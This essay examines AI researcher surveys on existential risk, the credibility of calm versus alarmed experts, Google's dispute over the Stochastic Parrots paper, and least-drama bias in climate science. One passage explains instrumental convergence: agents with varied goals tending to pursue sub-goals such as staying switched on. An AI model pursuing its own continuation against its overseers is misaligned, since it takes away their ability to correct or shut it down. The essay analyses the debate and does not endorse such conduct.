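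AI100's third report came out in November 2026 with a different tone. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists its twelve main findings, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. The project has changed its assessment as the technology changed, which speaks well for it. Readers of the press could easily have missed this. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covered the same document under the headline claim that AI "is not yet paying its way".

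### Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, sat on both the AAAI and the AI100 panels. In March 2016 he also surveyed 193 AAAI fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work, through an anonymous question sent by AAAI. He gave them Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the percentage of the 80 respondents who chose each answer, from which the number of people can be calculated.

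| Answer | People | Share of replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". He therefore grouped the 54 fellows who expected superintelligence in more than 25 years with the 20 who said it would never come, so that 74 of the 80, or 92.5%, seem to see nothing to worry about. Grouping the 54 with the 6 who expected it sooner instead gives 60 fellows, or 75%, who expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. Under Etzioni's grouping, a fellow who expected it in 2042 would be counted with those who said never.

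Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked the fellows when they expected superintelligence, without asking whether they thought it was a threat. A fellow who expected it to take 60 years could still be terrified of it. By 2019 AI Impacts was citing the article under a milder title, which said most experts thought AI was less of a threat than readers might think, but the survey couldn't support that either.

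Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people warning about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom would probably have landed in the same group, because he thought experts' forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. His book *Superintelligence* argues that work on the problem should start early because solving it may take a long time, and explicitly says the argument doesn't require a breakthrough to be near. Dafoe and Russell point out that Etzioni's reasoning would also excuse people from worrying about climate change.

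Their own figures need care too. They suggest that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". But expecting something isn't the same as thinking it inevitable, and the 60 fellows who expected it were 75% of those who replied and only 31% of those AAAI asked. They also cite a survey in which Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effects would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". That survey covered harm, so it is far more relevant than Etzioni's. But the figure combines bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, so it can't show how many respondents feared extinction.

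In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that he and his critics agreed on the need for data. He didn't defend the grouping. Elsewhere he was less dismissive than his headline, telling Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years. His real disagreement with Dafoe and Russell was about urgency. A headline saying that experts thought the threat was distant would have been much closer to what he had measured.

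### Three surveys and three questions

Later surveys reached far more people, and their results at first seem hard to reconcile. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of their questions, which asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". Among the 1,321 people who answered that version, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

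Half the answers were at or below 5%, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the mean to reach 16.2%. The field appears modestly worried if a writer reports only the median, but the mean alone makes it sound as though a typical researcher gives odds of about one in six.

Papers have both understated and overstated the survey's results. Depending on the wording of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) calls this a "non-negligible proportion", though the higher figure is more than half. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the lower figure, 38%, as evidence of a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. That overstates the result, because the other 62% gave such outcomes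 less than a 10% chance.

The choice of respondents can raise an estimate as easily as lower it. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. People who attend such an event are not a fair sample of opinion, and neither is a panel that an AI society picks from its own members.

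University College London (UCL) ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. It invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that Grace's question treats researchers as if they could predict the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. This is a reasonable objection, since people who build AI needn't be good forecasters.

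One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. Existential risk came to 3.4%. In the abstract, the team reports this as "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks" and takes it as a sign that researchers, much like Narayanan and Kapoor, see AI as a normal technology.

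The question asks for a person's biggest worry, and with so many categories, almost every worry gets a low score. Bias came to 4.5%, privacy to 4.0% and environmental harm to 1.3%, but these low scores are not evidence that AI researchers think bias is a myth. Similarly, we can't tell what someone who answered "misinformation" thinks of extinction.

How the team sorted the answers also matters. It counted existential risk separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The four categories together come to at most 10.4%, or less if some answers were counted in more than one. That is close to the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6%. Some of those answers were about milder problems, such as the loss of meaning when machines take over work, so 10.4% is too high for existential risk alone. But the team did combine related categories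 when it reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says further down that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. The headline does not mention this group.

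The third survey is much smaller. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with various statements. 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (78% in the abstract), and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that some people exaggerate it. But a journalist could use either figure to show what experts believe.

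| Survey | What the experts were judging | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Their single greatest worry about AI | 3.4% existential risk |
| Field, 2025 | Whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field, 2025 | Whether people generally overstate those risks | 43% agreed |

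A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, expects superintelligence in about 2045 and worries most about fake videos at the next election could give the typical answer to all of these surveys. In Grace's survey, this researcher would be exactly at the median. In UCL's, they would name misinformation and so be among the 97% who didn't name existential risk. Asked by Field whether colleagues should be concerned about catastrophes, they may well say yes, and may add that the loudest warnings are overstated. In 2016, Etzioni would have counted them among those who thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

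Estimates can also depend on how a survey defines a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, and counted a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing one by 2030 if people carried on as usual. That sounds far more alarming than Grace's median, but a bad enough series of cyberattacks could cause a $100 billion loss without threatening humanity.

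All three surveys in the table also predate the mathematical results and unauthorised hacks of 2026. The UCL paper appeared in March 2026, but its survey answers were already more than a year and a half old.

### Low concern and low familiarity

Field also asked the experts how well they knew some ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of the idea, and probably a good many more.

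Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Familiarity with another idea, scalable oversight, looks more closely tied to opinion. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the experts who knew about it, 15% thought that people can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest, though the first group had at most about 25 people.

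A few safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Their average scores in Field's results are all multiples of one seventh (11/7 is 1.57, and 13/7 is 1.86), which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. They were far less likely than the others to call the risks overstated, and they presumably knew the vocabulary of their own field. If they scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on the five-step familiarity scale, and familiarity was unrelated to that view among the other respondents, the whole sample would still show a correlation of between −0.15 and −0.2, by a rough calculation. A correlation among the academics alone would be more informative.

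Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, more than from disagreeing with it. That may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who enter AI safety pick up its terms and opinions together. Knowing more about a subject can go with believing in it whether the belief is well founded, as with vaccines, or not, as with tarot. A correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and worrying about AI therefore can't show whether the worry is well founded.

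Field ran a small experiment that bears on cause and effect. Participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each passage, and a five-minute extract is a poor substitute for knowing a subject.

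The familiarity figures are more useful for judging how much weight an expert's calm deserves. If most of Field's respondents knew little or nothing about one of the main arguments for catastrophe, many of those who called the risk overstated can't have studied that argument before dismissing the risk. They may have had other good reasons, such as a low opinion of current methods, but a reader shouldn't assume they examined the case and found it weak. The same caution applies to the worried respondents. They were slightly less familiar with the technical side of machine learning, so a sceptic could attribute their alarm to ignorance of engineering as easily as Field attributes scepticism to ignorance of AI safety.

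## Whose calm is believed

An expert's composure persuades people partly because of who the expert is. When a senior professor calmly says there is little to fear, listeners tend to take it as a judgement, but when a campaigner says just as calmly that there is a lot to fear, they may think the speaker is promoting a cause. The professor has more standing, which is the credit a speaker gets from job, field, sex, race or reputation before anyone has heard the argument.

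Some speakers have earned their standing. A structural engineer knows more about bridges than a novelist does, and a reader who can't do the calculations is right to trust the engineer more. Standing causes trouble when it changes how people hear a speaker's tone without making the speaker more likely to be right.

### The modest witness

The link between modesty and belief is about as old as experimental science. *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), by the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, describes how Robert Boyle persuaded the scholars of 1660s England to accept the results of his experiments with an air pump, an expensive, leaky machine that very few people owned. Boyle ran his trials in front of witnesses, reported failures as well as successes, and wrote in a plain, hesitant style, so that he seemed to be describing nature instead of arguing for himself. The witnesses' rank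 also mattered. Shapin's *A Social History of Truth* (1994) argues that English gentlemen trusted each other's word because a man with his own income seemed to have no reason to lie. The assistants who worked the pump for a wage were trusted much less.

This rule made some sense, and similar reasoning makes an academic's warning about AI more credible than a company's. But it was based only on the motive to lie. An assistant who handled the pump every day may well have understood its leaks better than the gentlemen watching.

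Donna Haraway, a historian of science, objected in *Modest_Witness@Second_Millennium* (1997) that Shapin and Schaffer had examined the witnesses' rank but taken their sex for granted. She retells Boyle's anecdote about some ladies who, watching a bird suffocate in the pump, demanded that he let the air back in. The men held later trials at night to avoid such interruptions. The ladies' distress didn't make them worse observers, but it excluded them from the people whose observations counted. Haraway's modest witness is a man whose own interests have become invisible, so his reports seem to come straight from the facts.

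Thomas Gieryn, who coined "boundary work", showed in a 1983 essay that scientists define science differently depending on the rival they face. In his main example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall described science as practical and tied to observation when he argued against the clergy. Against engineers, who had a better claim to be practical, he described it as pure inquiry that needed no use to justify it. Both descriptions were partly true. But a reader who wants to know whether someone is outside a field for a good reason can check whether the field's members apply the same standard when it would exclude their friends.

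In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker says a speaker suffers "testimonial injustice" when a hearer's prejudice leads them to give the speaker too little credibility. One of her examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects Ripley of killing her fiancé, but the fiancé's father tells her that "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". He treats her agitation as a reason to ignore her evidence, even though the evidence is what agitated her.

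Fricker's definition excludes much ordinary disbelief. Someone who discounts a forecaster for a string of failed forecasts commits no injustice, because no prejudice is involved. A speaker who does suffer the injustice can still be wrong.

### Experiments with anger and advocacy

To test whether a speaker's standing changes how people hear their tone, experimenters keep the words fixed and change the speaker. In the best-known study, published in 2008, Victoria Brescoll and Eric Uhlmann showed people a video of a job interview in which an applicant described losing an important client and said it had made them angry or sad. On average, viewers thought the angry man should earn almost $38,000 and the angry woman about $23,500. They suggested around $30,000 for both the sad man and the sad woman. In a further experiment, the gap between angry men and women disappeared when the applicants gave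 an outside reason for their anger.

Pacific Standard's *Anger Reduces Women's Ability to Influence Others* describes another experiment, in which people deliberated in a group with one holdout. The others began to doubt their own opinions when a male holdout became angry, but grew more confident that the holdout was wrong when an angry woman held the same position. Only 7% of participants changed their minds, so the anger affected confidence much more than decisions.

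Later work has not supported the finding about women. In *Anger at work* (2024), Roni Porat and Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran four experiments with 3,852 people, using the same methods as the earlier studies. In one, a colleague called Amanda or John complained about somebody using a laptop in a meeting. Readers thought an angry colleague deserved less status than a sad one (5.58 against 6.37 on an 11-point scale), whether the colleague was Amanda or John. In the experiment closest to the 2008 original, angry John received the lowest rating, 5.89, while angry Amanda received 6.45. Porat and Paluck count this as a real difference, but its P value of 0.03 misses the stricter threshold of 0.004 that they had set for that experiment. The safer conclusion is that anger lowers men's and women's status by about the same amount.

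A 2012 study reported that Black women, unlike White women, could behave dominantly towards an employee without losing status as leaders. *Can Agentic Black Women Get Ahead?* describes a repeat of that study with 1,996 people, in which Black women, White women and men all lost status.

Anger about injustice may be judged differently from anger about a laptop. PsyPost reports two studies of a political candidate called Sarah, who spoke about gender inequality either angrily or without emotion. Participants found the angry Sarah colder and more of a complainer, and were less willing to vote for her. The studies compared an angry woman with a calm one, so a man who spoke angrily about inequality might have been judged just as harshly.

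There is good evidence that anger damages a speaker, and much weaker evidence that it damages women more. This casts some doubt on the common claim that people dismiss women's warnings about AI as hysteria, but doesn't refute it, because reading about a stranger in an office is not much like a professional dispute that goes on for years.

In Porat and Paluck's study, readers no longer took status away from an angry applicant when the anger was at a colleague whose personal errand had lost them the client. People forgive anger if they can see what caused it. A speaker who is alarmed about AI is therefore likely to lose the most credibility with people who don't already believe in the danger, who are also the people the speaker most needs to convince.

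Advocacy seems to harm a scientist's credibility less than anger does. According to The Conversation, in 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues asked more than 1,200 American adults to read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The posts ranged from a plain research finding to calls for particular policies. ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six kinds of statement did not harm his credibility, and that the exception was a call for more nuclear power.

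*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch experiment in which 996 people read an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version. The others read the same facts plus advocacy, in which the professor said he had dug up his own tiles and told everyone else to do the same. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed to care, but the average score for both versions was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. Readers already worried about climate change tended to prefer the advocate, while unworried readers tended to prefer the neutral professor.

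Scientists who worry that speaking out will ruin them can take some comfort from these results, but as a topic, AI catastrophe is closer to nuclear power than to garden tiles. Both fictional scientists were also men with secure credentials, so the experiments suggest that people with high standing can advocate without ruining themselves, but don't show whether others can.

### The white male effect

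Standing may also affect how calm people feel in the first place. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz analysed a survey in which 1,512 Americans rated 25 environmental and health hazards. White men consistently rated the risks lower than white women, non-white men and non-white women did. Researchers call this the "white male effect".

The name is misleading, because about 30% of the white men produced most of the difference by rating the risks extremely low. The other 70% rated them much as everyone else did. The 30% were better educated, richer, more conservative and more trusting of the authorities. Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less danger in technology because they build, manage and profit from so much of it.

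Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2007, after surveying about 1,800 Americans. They found the effect mainly among white men who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom. Once they accounted for those values, race and sex explained little about fears of guns or pollution. In their view, people resist evidence of a danger when accepting it would discredit something that gives them status. In 2011 Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid looked for the effect in Sweden, where men and women are more equal, and found no clear difference in how much risk the two sexes saw. People with a foreign background still saw more risk than native Swedes. The Swedish results fit an explanation based on social position better than one based on biology.

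AI experts also differ by sex. In *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported a survey of 1,013 American AI experts. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the women. A 27-point gap among people who work on the same technology suggests that something besides technical knowledge affects their answers. The cause may be values or personal experience, or men and women may work in different parts of the field. A researcher who audits hiring software sees more failures than one who designs chips. Pew asked about AI's overall effect, so the answers don't reveal how many of these experts feared extinction.

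None of these surveys measured who was right. For some hazards, the unworried white men may have been closer to the truth than everyone else. The theory also fits AI companies poorly. If building and profiting from a technology made people calm about it, well-paid researchers like Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks should be among the least worried people.

### Google and the Stochastic Parrots paper

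In the best-documented dispute over tone in AI research, Google demanded balance from people writing about present harms. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a 12-person AI ethics team at the company. Gebru was known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes on white men. In autumn 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and other Google employees wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

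The paper contains no new experiments and draws on earlier studies to discuss the risks of large language models, such as their energy use and the biases they absorb from huge collections of text. It mentions BERT, Google's own language model, more than a dozen times. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* quotes Wired's report that an academic who saw the submitted paper found it "middle of the road".

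In a last-minute video meeting in late November, Google executive Megan Kacholia ordered Gebru to retract the paper, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's version and the company's. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. Her manager could read her a confidential list of objections but couldn't tell her who had written it. By her account, whoever wrote the list objected that the paper was too bleak about the technology. She wrote a detailed reply, and Google repeated the order.

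Gebru then said she would stay only if Google met certain conditions, including naming everyone it had consulted, and offered to agree on a leaving date if it refused. She also sent an angry email to an internal list for women and their allies, telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them. Google said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her.

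Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff:

- The authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for a review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments.
- The paper discussed the environmental cost of large models but ignored newer research showing that they could be much more efficient.
- It raised concerns about bias but left out recent work on reducing it.

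The two accounts of the timing may both be true, since Gebru could have warned the public relations team early and still filed the finished paper late. Reviewers often make complaints like Dean's about content. A survey of a technology's harms should mention research that reduces them, and anyone who thinks the paper was one-sided can argue that from its text. Still, an author can fill such a gap with a few paragraphs, and Gebru had asked what she could change, but Google told her to withdraw the paper.

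Google also reportedly held the email against her, calling it "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". The email's tone has no bearing on whether language models are biased, though an employer may have good reasons to object to an email like that.

One reader of Language Log thought that Google engineers had technical objections but were afraid to raise them openly in case Gebru accused them of racism or sexism. Another replied that the first reader had credited the managers with all the technical arguments and Gebru with all the emotion, although Gebru had published research and Google had not explained itself. The engineers may have been afraid, and that would be a reason to keep their names secret, but it doesn't explain why Google wouldn't give Gebru the objections in writing with the names removed.

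A fair rule of balance would also require cheerful papers to discuss known harms. Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) described a review system that worked in the other direction. Since about June, Google had asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, the company asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light.

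One of these papers was about software that recommends videos and news. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but also not to hide from the real challenges. The draft had warned that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It also leaves out YouTube, which the draft had named. Both versions could be accurate, because the same software can spread good and bad information, but the published one would leave a reader much calmer.

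Under the review, Google still let researchers publish their finding that AI systems can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, after more than 100 emails and the removal of a passage on the legal risks. Reuters couldn't establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the new review, so the dispute over it may have had a separate cause. Google declined to comment on the Reuters report.

The recommendation paper comes close to a controlled experiment on calm, because only its tone and choice of facts changed after the manager's request. The authors, the software and, as far as anyone has reported, the findings stayed the same. The change doesn't show that the researchers became less worried, so the measured tone of a company's published research is poor evidence that its researchers found little to worry about.

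Gebru, Bender and Mitchell were also among the authors who accused the 2023 pause letter of "fearmongering", even though Google had complained that their own paper was too bleak. Both complaints may have been right, but people whose tone has been criticized evidently still criticize the tone of others.

### How safety researchers lose and withhold credit

People who worry about extinction also lose credibility because of their professional standing. In a 2021 paper on scepticism about AI risk, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists the objection that many leading safety researchers don't write code and so can't judge the danger. He answers that people don't have to work in a laboratory to understand that biological weapons could cause a pandemic.

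That answers only part of the objection. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory can see that an engineered plague would be terrible, but laboratory experience helps a lot in judging how hard it would be to make one. Similarly, a philosopher may reason well about what a superintelligence would do, but an engineer is better placed to judge how soon anyone could build one. The objection also applies to fewer people than it used to, because many of those who now warn about AI train and test models for a living. Critics still attack their credentials, as Jacob Coxon found when he resigned from Anthropic.

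Yampolskiy also questions the sceptics' standing. He discounts commentators from outside AI, such as psychologists and web developers, as non-experts, and people in industry for their conflicts of interest. He discounts most AI researchers as the wrong experts, because someone who knows all about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. Each point has some merit, especially the last. Together, though, they disqualify almost everyone except AI safety researchers, most of whom chose their field because they think the danger is real.

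He then cites a "broad consensus" in the AI safety community and beyond, but when sceptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that reality isn't decided by vote. By that reasoning, a majority of safety researchers can be wrong too. Tyndall was similarly inconsistent, using one definition of science for the clergy and another for the engineers.

### Separating evidence from position

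A person's calm about AI risk should change with new findings if it is based on evidence, and with a new job if it depends on their position. For example, the researcher Bart Selman and his colleagues became more worried as AI improved, and Paul Christiano's warning stayed much the same when he changed jobs.

Geoffrey Hinton's beliefs about AI seem to have followed the evidence, but how freely he spoke about them depended on his job. He has said that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, and that the progress of language models changed his mind. He was still at Google when that happened, and he left in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company. Anyone who judged his opinion in early 2023 by his public statements would have thought him calmer than he was.

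A few famous people aren't a fair sample. A proper test would follow a large group of researchers as some of them change employers. Suppose a survey asks 200 university researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction, and asks them again two years later, when 100 of them have joined AI companies. Both groups start with an average of 5%. In the second survey, those who stayed average 9% and those who moved average 6%. The 4-point rise among those who stayed is a rough estimate of the effect of new evidence, and the 3-point gap between the groups is a rough estimate of the effect of the new job.

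Even this test would have two weaknesses. Researchers who were already becoming less worried might be more likely to accept a job at an AI company, in which case their change in views would have led to the job. And people inside the companies see models that the public hasn't seen, so a new job also gives them new evidence. Departures are more informative on the second point, because someone who leaves a company gives up the salary but keeps the knowledge. A survey could also ask people the same questions once in public and once anonymously. If they expressed more worry anonymously, their public calm would depend partly on the audience.

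The big surveys by Grace, O'Donovan and their colleagues can't be used to answer the question because they record views at a single point in time. Researchers could use them to compare the views of people in companies and universities, but any difference might only reflect who chooses to work where.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. On any given topic, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix, so at least on this podcast, the reassuring guests relied on facts about as much as the alarmed ones did.

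Pessimistic conclusions came with slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue more fully, as one would expect of speakers who start with less credibility. Catastrophe may also take more steps to explain, and each extra step is another point where the argument could be wrong.

The two sides of the existential risk debate rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, described today's technology in much the same way, but differed over how fast AI will improve and whether people will be able to recover from its failures. Present evidence only loosely constrains such forecasts, so a person's job or friends could strongly influence them. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people hold their views.

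Evidence that a person's calm comes from their position is a reason to stop treating that calm as support for their view. But rejecting the view because of who holds it would be a genetic fallacy, whether the person is a white man, an AI executive or a safety researcher who can't code. On the podcast, LeCun argued that people will have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and that these assistants will block the attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He runs an AI company, but his claim should be judged by testing how well such assistants block manipulation.

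## Why people who are worried speak mildly

People who expect alarm to damage their reputation have a reason to sound less worried than they are. An expert who fears a catastrophe may give a lower estimate, add caveats or talk about a milder risk. Listeners may take this restraint as evidence that the risk is small. The next expert who wants to raise the alarm has to depart further from what respectable people seem to think, which puts their reputation at greater risk. This cycle can continue without anyone lying outright or noticing it.

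Suppose a group of experts has studied the risk of an AI catastrophe and privately puts it at 20%. They don't want to look hysterical, so in public they say 10%. A second group, which hasn't studied the question, adopts the 10% figure as its own view and says 5% in public for the same reason. A later group then adopts the 5% figure and says 2.5%.

| Group | Private estimate | Public estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
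| Experts who studied the risk | 20% | 10% |
| People who copied them | 10% | 5% |
| People who copied the copiers | 5% | 2.5% |

The public figure is now 2.5%, an eighth of the original 20% estimate, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Someone who says 20% in public is now giving eight times the latest figure, when at the start it would have been only twice the public figure of 10%. A listener who suspects that experts halve their estimates, and doubles the latest figure to compensate, gets only 5%.

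The public estimate stops falling if people do some of their own reading. If each new group gives equal weight to the evidence, which still points to 20%, and to the latest public figure, the estimate settles at about 6.7%, a third of what the evidence supports.

The same feedback loop can also raise the estimates people state. In a community that admires alarm, people who privately believe a risk is 5% might say 10%, and newcomers might adopt that figure and say 20%. So the arithmetic can't show whether real experts understate dangers.

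### Least-drama bias in climate science

Climate scientists have published forecasts since the late 1980s, so researchers can compare their predictions with what happened. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed several such comparisons in *Climate change prediction*. They concluded that climate scientists, whom critics had accused of alarmism, were if anything biased the other way. Brysse and colleagues called this bias "erring on the side of least drama", the tendency of scientists to understate alarming findings in order to appear restrained.

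Sea level is their clearest example. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, predicted an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the IPCC's models had predicted. The panel's temperature forecasts were more accurate, though its first report predicted more warming than followed. Still, the recent forecasts were too low more often than too high.

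For its 2007 report, the IPCC had to decide how to account for the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres if it collapsed over the following centuries or millennia. New observations showed parts of it changing much faster than models had predicted. The IPCC assumed that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant and projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, with a caveat. It could instead have published several rough estimates, or described its total as a probable minimum. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

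Several of the authors told interviewers that this was the best judgement they could make at the time. Brysse and colleagues accept that it may have been, and that it is too early to know whether the range is too low. But when authors leave out a change because nobody can calculate it, the total is the same as if they had predicted that it won't happen.

Scientists had already seen others ridiculed for a warning that did not come true. In February 1992, NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a scientist at another government agency implied that it was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In the winter of 2010–11,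 a hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to those of some Antarctic years.

NASA had predicted too much in the ozone case, so that case shows how raising an alarm can backfire, not how scientists understate risks. The most direct evidence of understatement comes from Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole. In a 2009 interview, he suggested that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's recent scenarios were worse than the figures in its report. The loop requires this gap between private and public estimates, although the evidence here is one scientist's impression of what his colleagues thought.

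In 2007, the climate modeller James Hansen complained of "scientific reticence". He described pressure on scientists to write papers that don't push too far and are "larded with caveats", and attributed it to a wish to avoid being even slightly wrong. Brysse and colleagues reply that people who merely feared being wrong would err in both directions, so scientists must especially fear predicting too much. Hansen made a similar point in a later book, writing that scientists fear crying wolf more immediately than they fear fiddling while Rome burns.

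Political attacks are one possible source of this lopsided fear. Industry vilified the climate scientist Ben Santer after the IPCC's 1995 report, and an ozone chemist told Brysse and colleagues that this had made later authors more cautious. But the team doubts that attacks explain everything, because the IPCC draws its authors from all over the world. Many geologists in the 1980s also showed the same reluctance when they resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, though no industry had a stake in the question. The palaeontologist Dale Russell thought his colleagues were following a "principle of minimum astonishment".

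Brysse and colleagues blame this mildness mostly on values that usually serve science well. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, so a frightening conclusion feels improper to them and they demand more evidence for it. Brysse and colleagues suspect this tendency is strongest in groups that have to reach a consensus. If they are right, readers should be more wary of a mild report by a panel, such as the one the AAAI convened in 2008, than of a mild paper by one of its members.

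The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt disputed this account in a 2018 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, calling the examples "weak tea" as evidence of a general bias. He thought they showed that scientists prefer to work with what they can calculate, and that they need to state more clearly what a forecast depends on. He also pointed out that some scientists happily make dramatic predictions. A few forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by extending a curve, and Schmidt criticised their claims for having no physical basis rather than for being dramatic.

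Schmidt also warned that the idea of reticence is too convenient. Anyone who likes an exciting doomsday theory can use the idea to dismiss every scientist who disagrees, and it is hard to refute because reticent scientists won't admit to being reticent. The same could happen with AI if people treat a researcher's calm as a sign of hidden fear, because then nothing the researcher says can count against the danger.

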